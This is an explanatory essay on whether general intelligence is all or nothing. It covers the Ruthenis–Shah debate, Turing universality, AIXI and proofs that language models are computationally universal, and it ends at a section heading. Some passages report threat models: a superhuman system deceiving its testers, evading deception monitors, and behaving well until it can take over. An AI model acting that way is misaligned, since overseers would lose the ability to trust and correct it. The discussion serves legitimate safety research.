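# Is general intelligence all or nothing? Universality, self-made abstractions and the case for a sharp threshold in AI capability growth

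## The claim that general intelligence is all or nothing

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in any field, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the standard example, while a chess program lacks it, however strong its play. A machine with this ability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and AI forecasters disagree about how it would arrive. On the binary view, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and a system that acquires it begins to improve much faster. On the continuous view, the underlying abilities grow gradually, so passing a threshold brings no jump. The disagreement matters most in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, because researchers can experiment only on existing systems and need to know whether the lessons will hold for stronger ones.

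The idea of a threshold goes back to the early years of the field. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine good enough to design a better one would set off an "explosion". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) quotes his further guess that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it neared a critical size, so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. The best-known version of the idea is in Good's 1965 essay on the "ultraintelligent machine". He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design machines better than they could. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, debated the point at length with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky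 thought a single AI project could go quickly from modest to overwhelming ability, and pointed to cascades (one discovery opening the way to the next), cycles, insight, recursion (a mind improving its own ability to improve itself) and unknown unknowns. Hanson expected ability to accumulate from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, spread over many teams, with none of them decisive.

In May 2023 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, restated the threshold idea unusually explicitly in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. Without claiming to speak for them, Ruthenis defended a pessimistic outlook shared by Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Nate Soares and John Wentworth, and traced it to a single belief, that general intelligence is binary. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the 2025 paper just mentioned, disagreed in the comments. Shah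 has worked on alignment since 2017 and heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. When Ruthenis asked him where he disagreed, Shah said he had learned from experience that this disagreement was "pretty intractable to talk through", and that he now just tried to understand the position well enough to notice if its predictions started coming true. He still outlined his objections, and the replies that followed include steps of the argument that the post had left out.

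### The argument in four premises

Ruthenis never set the argument out as a list. Put together from the post and the comments, it runs as follows.

1. Universality is a yes-or-no property.
2. A mind that can build its own abstractions, chain them and plan with them is universal in the sense that matters.
3. Such a mind improves without outside signals.
4. The feedback loop this creates is much stronger than the loops already running, because existing data determine better theories than anyone has found.

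If all four hold, a system's growth changes sharply when it becomes universal.

Universality here means the ability to do everything in some defined class, given enough time and memory. Ruthenis takes the idea from computing, where a Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory, and a system that falls just short of this is far more limited. Ruthenis draws a second analogy from probability theory, whose rules follow uniquely from a few requirements on consistent reasoning. Perhaps there is likewise only one way to build certain other capabilities. Ruthenis presents both as analogies, and they show that some important properties are binary but don't establish whether general intelligence is one of them.

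Premise 2 is meant to answer it. An abstraction is a concept that stands for many details at once and can be reasoned with in their place, as a strategy stands for a long run of chess moves or a market for a mass of traders. The new concept follows its own rules, much as a ball behaves differently from the particles in it. Chaining means repeatedly building new abstractions from ones the system made earlier. On this account, a mind that could form whatever concept the next level required could model anything, within limits of memory and speed. It would also have to plan with a new concept immediately, as a person can work out decent tic-tac-toe moves from the rules alone. Ruthenis therefore does not equate general intelligence with Turing-completeness. In the comments, Ruthenis describes general intelligence as a method of planning that accepts any concept as input and has Turing-completeness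 as a prerequisite, and says it inherits its all-or-nothing character from that prerequisite.

That step is weaker than it looks, because a planner might handle some unfamiliar concepts well, others clumsily and others not at all, even if its machinery for representing them were fully universal. Similarly, a person either has a driving licence or doesn't, but licensed drivers vary in skill. Ruthenis needs an independent reason to think that planning with new concepts is all or nothing.

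Premise 3 concerns where improvement comes from. An outside signal is information from beyond a system's own thinking about whether it is right, such as the result of an experiment, a reward or the output of a proof checker. According to Ruthenis, a system that is not yet universal depends on such signals to refine its heuristics, the rules of thumb it learned in training. A universal system can extend chains of its own concepts without them, and this becomes its main way of thinking. The premise therefore requires that a mind can usually tell by thought alone whether a link in the chain is sound, since errors would otherwise accumulate in a long chain.

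Premise 4 came up only because Shah asked for it. He pointed out that AI research already yields better AI, which gives human researchers better assistance and so speeds up AI research, and he asked why one more feedback loop would overpower the existing ones. Ruthenis replied that the case rests on the assumption that existing scientific data are already enough for a good enough mind to work out new laws of physics, new kinds of engineering and new techniques of psychological manipulation, even if all experiments stopped today. Progress would then be limited by the speed of thinking, and a machine can think much faster than people can run experiments. As evidence, Ruthenis cited programs that predict how proteins fold better than any method people had written by hand. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, because even if premises 1 to 3 are all true, growth could remain quite ordinary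 if a mind working alone soon ran out of things to learn from the data.

### Shah's reply

Shah agreed that universality is binary but denied that much follows from it. He expects the underlying quantities, such as the complexity and generality of the heuristics a system has learned, to rise fairly steadily. A system counts as universal once these pass some level, but nothing special happens to them at that point. Being taller than a metre and a half is also a yes-or-no property, yet a child who grows steadily at five centimetres a year grows no faster in the week they pass that height.

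Besides universality, Ruthenis had named adapting actively to new situations and steering towards goals as marks of general intelligence. Shah did not think these two were binary, even in the limited sense he allowed for universality. He also thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 (systems trained to predict text) already had what universality requires, though he said this depends on how one defines universality and that he had not thought about it carefully. If he was right, AI had already crossed the threshold by 2023 without setting off an explosion.

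He also agreed that there is a threshold at which a system can meaningfully build and chain new abstractions, and that passing it can start a new feedback loop. But he wanted a reason to think the loop would be powerful. Shah and colleagues argue similarly in a later paper. Of all the conceptual arguments for future jumps, they find those about thresholds the most compelling, for instance that reasoning might at some point become coherent enough to unlock many abilities together. But they reply that thresholds are also common in other technologies, where sudden leaps in overall progress are rare. It is reasonable to start by assuming that AI will follow the same pattern, though that assumption would carry less weight if general intelligence differed from other technologies in the way Ruthenis supposes.

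### Mechanism, level and growth rate

Near the end of the exchange, Shah noted in brackets that the two of them were now discussing a discontinuity in the gradient of capabilities rather than in the capabilities themselves. This distinction deserves more attention than he gave it, because "discontinuity" can mean a sudden change in how a system works, how capable it is, or how fast it improves.

Suppose testers score a system every month, and its score has been rising by one point each time. At the end of month 12, training completes a new component that allows the system to build on its own concepts. The scores might then go in any of these ways:

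| What changes suddenly | Month 11 | Month 12 | Month 13 | Month 14 | Month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism only | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Mechanism and level | 11 | 12 | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| Mechanism and growth rate | 11 | 12 | 17 | 22 | 27 |

If only the mechanism changes, the system works differently inside, but its scores don't show it. A discontinuity in level appears as one large jump in scores, after which progress returns to its old pace. A discontinuity in growth rate makes scores rise faster from then on, without a single jump.

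Premises 1 and 2 are about mechanism. Shah's point about steadily rising quantities is a good objection to a leap in level. Ruthenis answered it with an argument about growth rate, and Shah granted that a large enough break in growth has much the same consequences as a leap. If the score in the last row rose by 500 points a month instead of 5, for example, testers who looked once a month could hardly tell this from a leap. The remaining dispute is about how much faster growth becomes, and the yes-or-no character of universality cannot settle that. Whether growth sustains itself depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces, and that amount may pass its critical value gradually or suddenly.

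The table also omits the developers' inputs. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, though not necessarily with calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort rises sharply, and capability could leap from one month to the next while staying on trend for that effort. Shah and colleagues would still count a drastic enough acceleration relative to the inputs as a jump, so the two sides could make different predictions. The difference is hard to test because it is unclear whether a system's private thinking should count as research effort. If it does, even the runaway that Ruthenis describes might be on trend.

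People can expect very fast progress without accepting the binary view. Ruthenis names Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, among those who do not share the unforgiving outlook. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano argued in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI capabilities will probably rise much faster in 2027 and 2028 because AI is automating AI research, a feedback loop that is already running.

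### A weak general intelligence

Ruthenis allows, in a caveat in the 2023 post, that the change in mechanism may come somewhat before the visible change in capability, so a system may not be able to outwit humanity as soon as it becomes universal. The new component may have little computing power. The rest of the system may seldom use it, or may override it with older heuristics, as instinct sometimes overrides a person's considered decision. Using it well may also take skills that the system has yet to learn. Ruthenis compares this to our own species, which hunted and gathered for thousands of years after its brain had reached modern size.

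The possibility of a weak version seems to support the other side, because developers could find it, experiment on it and correct their mistakes before a strong one arrived. Ruthenis doubts they would manage it. Nearly everything such a system did would still come from the old heuristics, so developers would mostly learn about those from their experiments. The weak stage might also be short. If language models can do so much without general intelligence, the first model to acquire it would have far more computing power than it needed, and could go from weak to superhuman within a few steps of one training run. Developers might also fail to recognise a weak general intelligence, because from outside it looks very similar to a system with an enormous stock of ready-made solutions.

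Shah argued that if the discontinuity can end at or below human level, developers can iterate after all. He suggested increasing the resources of almost-human systems very slowly and watching what happens. Ruthenis agreed that the core of the plan was workable, but thought a mildly superhuman system would already be too dangerous to experiment on and would likely be good at deceiving its testers. Shah was not persuaded that such a system could clearly defeat everyone, since it might not have the computing power to run vast numbers of copies.

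Ruthenis and Shah also discussed how to detect general intelligence from behaviour. Ruthenis considered training a system on everything known up to some year and checking whether it could reproduce later discoveries. Success would prove little if the gap were only a few years, because most of the work would already be in the data, and a model that has read every field can combine ideas from physics and biology that no single expert knows. If the gap ran from 1940 to 2020, failure wouldn't rule out general intelligence, since most humans would fail too and Ruthenis counts nearly all humans as generally intelligent. Shah suggested removing a whole field, such as complexity theory, from the training data, then giving the system the problems that first motivated the field to see if it could reinvent it. Ruthenis thought this worth pursuing.

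If outside tests cannot reveal a property, outside evidence cannot easily refute a claim about it either. In another discussion, Ruthenis said that a system which could learn completely novel domains and did not explode would falsify the view, but did not expect to find a convincing behavioural test before events settled the matter. The claim has also softened. In 2023 the claim was that a system without general intelligence would lack "truly transformative capabilities". By September 2025, commenting on a post by Zvi (2025), *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Ruthenis was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, yet gave roughly a 20% chance that they would scale to a transformative technology or a catastrophe. On this view, a system can transform the world without being an AGI, so knowing that a system lacks general intelligence is less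 useful for predicting what it will do.

### What developers would have to do differently

If the argument is right, Ruthenis says, safety methods developed on weaker systems will fail just when they are most needed. A monitoring tool might learn to spot the part of a network responsible for deception, but a system that can invent new ways of thinking could deceive by a route the tool does not cover. Deleting a dangerous ability would fail too, because such a system could rebuild it. Good behaviour that training has instilled as a set of heuristics may not last once the system begins to reflect on its own goals. Handing alignment research to a weaker AI would not help, in Ruthenis's view, because a system without general intelligence could contribute nothing new and one with it would itself need aligning first. Developers would get one attempt, though Ruthenis still leaned towards better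 than even odds of human survival.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends heavily on the opposite assumption, that capability rises smoothly with inputs. If it does, developers can test their methods at each stage, discover which beliefs were wrong, and prepare for the next few steps without preparing for arbitrarily powerful systems. The approach can tolerate some surprises, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, and a sudden gain should stay within a narrow area, where other weaknesses still limit what the model can accomplish. Shah has said that Google DeepMind sets its warning thresholds some way below the point of danger, so that developers can use tests of one model to judge whether the next is safe. A large enough jump in capability between tests would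 exceed that margin.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, which Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah called the good behaviour of present systems weak evidence about systems that people can no longer easily oversee. He said that AI systems will at some point become powerful enough to take over, and that safety techniques will have to keep working past that point, even against a system that behaves well until it knows it can succeed. He is optimistic partly because he thinks researchers can study the underlying difficulties beforehand, such as how to supervise a more capable system. Ruthenis agrees that safety techniques will have to work past such a point, but disagrees about how closely the systems just before it will resemble the ones just after. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.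 In an interview recorded in June 2026 and published by Tom Reed, he said that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence yet that they will keep working once AI passes human level.

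## Universality and how little it takes

Premise 1 comes from the theory of computation, where universality has an exact definition and is provably a yes-or-no property. How much this supports the rest of Ruthenis's argument depends on how hard universality is to acquire and what a universal system can do.

### Turing machines

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing wanted to settle whether some mechanical procedure could decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. He first had to define a mechanical procedure, so he described an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it follows the rule, from a finite list, for its current state and the symbol under the head. The rule specifies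 which symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter next.

Turing showed that a single machine of this kind can imitate all the others. The user writes a description of another machine on the tape, followed by that machine's input, and the universal machine simulates it step by step. Nobody has found a mechanical procedure that no Turing machine can carry out, and most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that none exists. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can.

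Taking away a Turing machine's tape shows why universality is yes-or-no. What remains is a finite-state machine, whose only memory is its current state. Suppose one with ten states has to check whether brackets balance, so that "(())" passes and "(()" fails. If it is run separately on one opening bracket, two, three, and so on up to eleven, two of the eleven runs must end in the same state, because there are only ten. Suppose these are the runs with four and nine brackets. If four closing brackets are then added to each, the machine should accept the first string and reject the second, but it gives the same answer for both because it is in the same state and reads the same symbols. A machine with a million states fails in the same way at a greater depth. A Turing machine with a handful of states can handle any depth. It moves right to the first closing bracket, crosses it out, moves back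 to the nearest opening bracket, crosses that out too, and repeats until one kind runs out.

However, there are other sharp thresholds below Turing-completeness. A machine with a single stack, a memory from which it can take only the top item, can match nested brackets of several kinds but cannot check whether the second half of a text repeats the first. Adding a second stack makes it Turing-complete. A machine whose tape is only as long as its input can check the repetition and do much more, but it is still not Turing-complete. Ruthenis's remark that a system just short of Turing-completeness is far more limited is therefore true of some such systems, but in others the limitation is barely noticeable.

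### How low the bar is

Turing-completeness takes very little machinery. In 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, whose whole rulebook is a table of thirty entries. Rule 110 is simpler still. It governs a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and all the cells change together according to their own value and those of their two neighbours:

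| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is 110 in binary, which gives the rule its name. Starting from a single 1 among 0s, the pattern grows to 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that this rule can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. That row must contain an endlessly repeating pattern, so specialists call the rule weakly universal.

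A computer also needs only one kind of instruction. A common choice subtracts the number in one memory location from the number in another, then jumps to a given place in the program if the result is zero or less. To add A to B, a programmer subtracts A from a location that holds zero, which leaves minus A there, and then subtracts that from B. Multiplication is repeated addition, and with enough work a programmer could build a web browser this way.

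### What universality leaves out

Turing-completeness concerns what a system can compute eventually, not how much computation that takes. Universal search, a method the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973, illustrates the difference. It applies to any problem where one can check a proposed answer, such as finding the factors of a large number. The method runs every possible program at once, giving a program of L bits a 2^−L share of the computing time, so each extra bit halves the share. It checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one. If some program of L bits would solve the problem in t steps, the search finds the solution after roughly 2^L × t steps.

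Levin proved that no other method beats this one by more than a constant factor. That sounds like a recipe for general intelligence until one works out the constant. Suppose the program being sought needs a thousand steps, and the computer performs a billion steps a second:

| Length of the program | 2^L | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
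| 60 bits | about 1.2 × 10^18 | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years |

The last figure is about three million times the age of the universe, and a computer a billion times faster would still need 40 million years. A hundred bits is about thirteen typed characters, and hardly any useful program is that short.

The search is much shorter if the program can be found in parts. If the 100 bits consist of five 20-bit parts, and the searcher can check each part before going on to the next, five searches of about a million candidates each replace one search of 10^30. Much of what people call intelligence may be the ability to find such parts and ways of checking them. Universality provides neither the parts nor the checks, but a learner can collect useful parts one at a time, so this ability could grow gradually in a system that was universal from the start.

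Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent he proposed in 2000, extends the idea from solving problems to acting in the world. AIXI considers every program that could be generating what it observes, discards those that contradict its observations, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. It can therefore plan with any computable model, which is close to what Ruthenis asks of a general planner. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish, and no method can reliably identify those.

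Hutter's own bounded version considers only programs up to a length l that run for at most t steps, and needs on the order of 2^l × t steps for every decision. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a more practical version, which uses a much smaller class of models and samples possible futures. The same program learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man from experience alone. But no bounded version has rivalled specialised methods on the tasks they were built for. A specialised program starts with much of the knowledge it needs. A chess engine contains the rules of chess, and an image classifier typically has a built-in assumption that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a picture. A fully general method deliberately leaves out such knowledge, although every ten bits of it would cut the search about a thousandfold.

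### Language models as universal computers

A language model by itself is a finite-state machine. It reads at most a fixed amount of text, its context window, and with the randomness turned off it always produces the same output for the same text. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory that serves as a tape. The memory also holds one prompt, or written instruction, for each state of Neary and Woods's 15-state universal machine. Each prompt tells the model what to write, which way to move and which prompt comes next, depending on whether the current cell holds a 0 or a 1. Simple text-matching code fetches the prompts and stores the answers. Schuurmans tested all 29 possible cases, and the model got every one right. Any computation on the universal machine only repeats those cases, so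 the combined system can carry out any computation, given enough memory.

Schuurmans called the model's behaviour brittle and could not get the same result from some other models. He never got this one to handle "if-then-else" instructions reliably, so he rewrote the program to use only "if-then".

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did without the external memory. Their software appends whatever the model writes to the end of the text while a small window moves forward from the beginning, so the text serves as the memory. This matches a Lag system, a model of computation from the 1960s. They worked out a universal Lag system with 2,027 rules, put the rules into a prompt, and checked that Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every one correctly.

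Of those rules, 2,011 replace the symbol that the window leaves behind with a single symbol, so the text keeps its length. The other 16 replace it with two. Without those 16, the text could never grow and the system would not be Turing-complete, though a user would notice the difference only when a computation needed more space than its input. The threshold that premise 1 describes is therefore sharp, even in a working language model, and adding 16 rules to the other 2,011 is enough to cross it.

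The construction also shows how slow such a simulation can be. If the text holds n symbols, moving the simulated head one cell to the left takes 2n calls to the model, and moving it one cell to the right takes n(n−1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, a step to the left takes 200 calls and a step to the right takes 980,400, which would last more than eleven days at one call a second.

A network can be a universal computer without its own weights being trained. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, cut the Lag system to 1,857 rules and found a prompt that makes a version of Llama 4 follow them all. They then took networks with random weights, which had never seen any text. Without changing these networks, they trained a codebook, a pair of small networks that translate the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the random network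 and its outputs back into symbols. For random networks above a minimum size, which depended on the type of network, they found codebooks that let the networks carry out all 1,857 rules. Some learning was still needed to produce the codebook. But if a random network can be a universal computer, universality doesn't explain why a trained model is more capable.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", the ease with which a user can get it to do something, without changing what it can compute. They add that a model's reasoning failures can in principle be blamed on the prompt, because some prompt exists for every computable task. This is true but less helpful than it sounds, because the guarantee covers prompts that spell out the whole solution method, and a user who could write one would already know how to solve the problem.

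Researchers dispute whether these results apply to language models as people use them. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position: The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, point out that most proofs about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, let the window or the numerical precision grow with the input. Such a proof covers a family of ever larger models, whereas people use one fixed model. What a fixed model can compute depends on what the surrounding software does when the text outgrows the window. If the software replaces older text with a summary, as several coding assistants do, the system is still a finite-state machine, so it cannot check whether an arbitrarily long text is a palindrome or an arbitrarily long addition is right. If the model can read and write an external memory, the system is Turing-complete.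 If the software lets the model run Python programs, as today's coding agents do, the system is Turing-complete no matter how bad the model is.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, reach a similar conclusion and add an experiment. They prove that a single transformer of fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even if it writes out its reasoning, because rounding errors eventually obscure the details of a long text. Their agent, which adds a memory and simple tools for fetching and replacing text, is Turing-complete. They tested both on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. The single model had to answer in one go, while the agent chose one operation at a time, worked it out and wrote the result back.

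On expressions with 30 operations, the agent led by 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. On short ones it did no better, and sometimes worse, since every extra step is another chance to go wrong. With GLM-4.5-Air, accuracy over the whole set rose from 73% to 83%, so an architecture that is universal in theory still got about one expression in six wrong. All of these expressions are too short to be a good test of universality, because much weaker machines could handle them too. But the agent's advantage did grow gradually with the length of the expression.

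In all these proofs, the researchers supplied the program and the model only had to follow it. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) goes a little further. It describes a small transformer that learned to run a simple Turing-complete language from examples of random programs, and got every symbol right on the test tasks, within its context window. Executing programs is a separate ability from finding the right program for a new problem, which takes a great deal of computation with Levin's search.

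### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, gives universality a much larger role. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes what he calls the jump to universality, in which people gradually improve a system for some limited purpose until it suddenly covers everything in its domain. Numerals are one of his examples. With tally marks, or with a fixed stock of Roman letters, people soon reach numbers that are too large to write in practice, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position suffice for every whole number. (Not for every number, of course. The same digits need further conventions before they can express a half.)

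Deutsch thinks people have made a jump of this kind and are now universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He expects AI to arrive by a jump too, from something much less powerful, and does not think a chatbot gets any closer to thinking as it gets better at imitating people. His view is strictly binary, but he does not share Ruthenis's alarm, because if people are already universal, a machine can surpass them only in speed and memory, and people can always get more of both.

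One objection is that no physical system has infinite memory, so every brain and every computer is a finite-state machine and must fail the bracket test at some depth. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, that depth could be a number with 38 billion digits, so the failure doesn't matter in practice. But the sharp line then belongs to an idealised machine, while real machines differ in how much memory they have. Deutsch replies that people extend their minds with pencil, paper and computers, and he cites Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. This is a good reply as far as storage goes, because a Turing machine has used only a finite part of its tape at any point and just needs more to be available when it runs out.

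Even so, a limit on how much people can hold in mind can also limit what they can understand. To understand an explanation, a person has to hold enough of it in mind at once to see how the parts fit together, and writing the parts down doesn't ensure that anyone can do this. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Mathematicians can follow the strategy and rerun the program, but nobody grasps the whole proof the way a schoolchild can grasp one of Euclid's. If some law of nature had no simpler explanation than that, people might be able to use it indefinitely without ever understanding it.

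The reply about pencils also proves too much. Schuurmans gave Flan-U-PaLM an external memory, just as Deutsch gives Einstein one, and the result was a universal computer that had trouble with "if-then-else". If an external memory were enough to turn a finite mind into a universal explainer, that system would be one too.

Deutsch would not accept this, because he distinguishes explaining from computing, and the distinction is sound. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the questions or the answers. With enough paper and patience, a person could run any program this way without knowing what it was for. On Deutsch's account, people do more than follow instructions, because they create explanations. But Turing's theorem is about programs that somebody supplies, and no theorem shows that the ability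 to create explanations is all or nothing. That ability looks like a matter of degree. Many people who can explain how a bicycle works cannot follow general relativity, and hardly anyone could have invented the theory.

Deutsch separately argues that believing some things are beyond human understanding means believing the world is not explicable, which amounts to believing in the supernatural. But one can believe that everything has an explanation and still doubt that a particular species, with its particular brain, can find every explanation. That species would also find it hard to detect any blind spot it had.

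Deutsch's more recent remarks focus on motivation instead. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks nobody can test for general intelligence the way one tests software, because what sets people apart is that they choose their own motivations and have a history of doing so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test in which a future model solves quantum gravity and explains why it picked that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch said this would convince him. Choosing one's own motivations has little to do with Turing-completeness, and it is not obviously yes-or-no either, since a system might choose its own problems within a field that somebody else assigned to it.

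Even if Deutsch is right about the jump to universality, it need not make knowledge grow much faster. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that people were universal explainers for most of prehistory, but their knowledge hardly grew because their societies suppressed new ideas.

### Measures that come in degrees

Other researchers define intelligence so that a system can have more or less of it. In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Hutter proposed a measure they called universal intelligence. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

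Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An agent scores well by succeeding in many environments, and simple environments count for most. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, and every other agent lies somewhere below it. Nothing in the formula marks a point where general intelligence begins.

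The weakness is that K depends on the programming language. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a maze takes 2 bits to describe in one language and a card game takes 4. The maze then counts four times as much, so an agent that is good at mazes scores higher than one that is equally good at cards. In a language where the two lengths are reversed, the agent that is good at cards scores higher.

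The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure in 2019. He objected that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two programs reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal. Turing-complete systems can lie anywhere on this scale.

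Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any single scale can measure general intelligence, which they treat as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are vast numbers of goals and environments, and no privileged way to sort and weight them, so for any scoring formula there will be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. Humans look like the natural standard only because humans chose the tasks. They cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they do badly in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree along a great many dimensions, and that no system simply has it or lacks it.

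This objection to the binary view is weaker than it first appears. It follows from defining intelligence by what a system achieves, whereas Ruthenis is talking about the mechanism behind the achievements. A single mechanism could be present or absent even if performance varied along many dimensions. The argument also counts against the view that intelligence grows smoothly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if there is a scale to measure it on. Smooth growth requires such a scale too. Forecasters on both sides would do better to say which tasks they mean.

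### Premise 1

Premise 1 is true as a claim about Turing-completeness, but it adds almost nothing to the argument because systems acquire that property so easily. General-purpose computers have had it since the 1940s, limits on memory aside, and none of them began to improve itself as a result. Shah suspected that the language models of 2023 were already universal. This was correct in the Turing-complete sense, provided that the model had a memory to write to, and Schuurmans had published a proof of it four months before Ruthenis's post.

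Ruthenis can accept all of this, because Ruthenis's account of general intelligence also requires the general planner. If there is a sharp threshold, it has to come from the planner and from how hard it is for the planner to find useful concepts.

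## Building new abstractions and reasoning with them

Ruthenis's general planner must accept any goal, and it can use any model the mind constructs without practising first. Most learned behaviour is less flexible. A warehouse robot trained by reward to steer around shelves might come to recognise forklifts, but it would need further rewards to learn how to respond to them. With a general planner, it would need only a model of how forklifts move. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* also describes general intelligence as a "heuristics generator", which quickly finds workable guidelines for an unfamiliar environment.

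### Tic-tac-toe from the rules alone

In the comments, Ruthenis imagines a woman who forgets everything she knows about tic-tac-toe, reads the rules, and has an hour to think before she plays a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects her to win easily. She could play practice games in her head, but Ruthenis thinks she would start by analysing the rules and soon see that the centre is a good square.

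The board has eight winning lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals. The centre lies on four of them, each corner on three, and each remaining square on two. She might then notice that if she has two marks on a line and the third square is empty, she has a threat that the machine must respond to. Two threats at once make a fork, which wins the game because the machine can block only one. Suppose she holds the top-left and bottom-right corners, and the machine holds the centre and the top-right corner. If she takes the bottom-left corner, she blocks the machine's diagonal and threatens both the left column and the bottom row. This is chaining on a small scale, because threats are built from lines and forks from threats. She can plan a fork before she has ever played one.

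A computer can play tic-tac-toe perfectly without the analysis, by checking all 255,168 possible games. Programs can also plan from rules alone in larger games. In 2005 researchers at Stanford started a competition in general game playing, in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and have a short time to prepare. The first winner, Cluneplayer, derived heuristics by analysing the rules. CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007 and 2008, relied mainly on simulated games. Such programs can attempt any game the language can describe, but they play some much better than others, as one would expect if general planning came in degrees. Ruthenis could object that people had already turned each game into a model for the program, whereas a general intelligence has to build its own models.

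Ruthenis thinks that building models and planning with them are each nearly useless without the other. A mind gains nothing from inventing a concept that its planner cannot use, and could just as well wait for experience to supply both the concept and a response to it. A general planner with no new concepts to work with does no better than trial and error. If neither ability is useful alone, the benefit should appear suddenly once a mind has both.

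The fact that inventing concepts and planning with them depend on each other is a good argument for a threshold only if each ability arrives complete, and both can improve gradually. A planner that can use one new concept in ten already makes it worth inventing a few, and having those concepts makes a slightly better planner useful. Cars and paved roads also needed each other, and they spread together over decades.

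### Architecture, algorithm or content

In a comment on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, cfoster0 asked Ruthenis whether the threshold was in the architecture of the mind, in the algorithm it runs, or in what that algorithm has learned. cfoster0 expected no jump from any of them. In cfoster0's view, there is a sharp threshold in architecture, but computers passed it long ago. General problem-solving algorithms exist too, including gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, but none is efficient at everything. The content of human minds has changed enormously, but it accumulated gradually.

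Ruthenis chose architecture, then added the planner, which is an algorithm. cfoster0 replied that engineers had been combining general-purpose computers with planning algorithms for decades, and that most of the progress had come from other changes, such as better concepts and heuristics. Ruthenis answered that general intelligence is an algorithm for deriving those other changes systematically. cfoster0 doubted that any simple algorithm derives most of them. The scientific method, for example, is a general strategy, but a biologist who knows only the method still has nearly all of biology to learn.

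Ruthenis conceded in this exchange that the algorithm is useful only on top of a complicated model of the world and a large stock of heuristics, arguing that otherwise researchers would have discovered it last century and written it by hand. But if the model and heuristics accumulate gradually, the algorithm's usefulness may increase gradually as well.

### How DreamCoder builds a library

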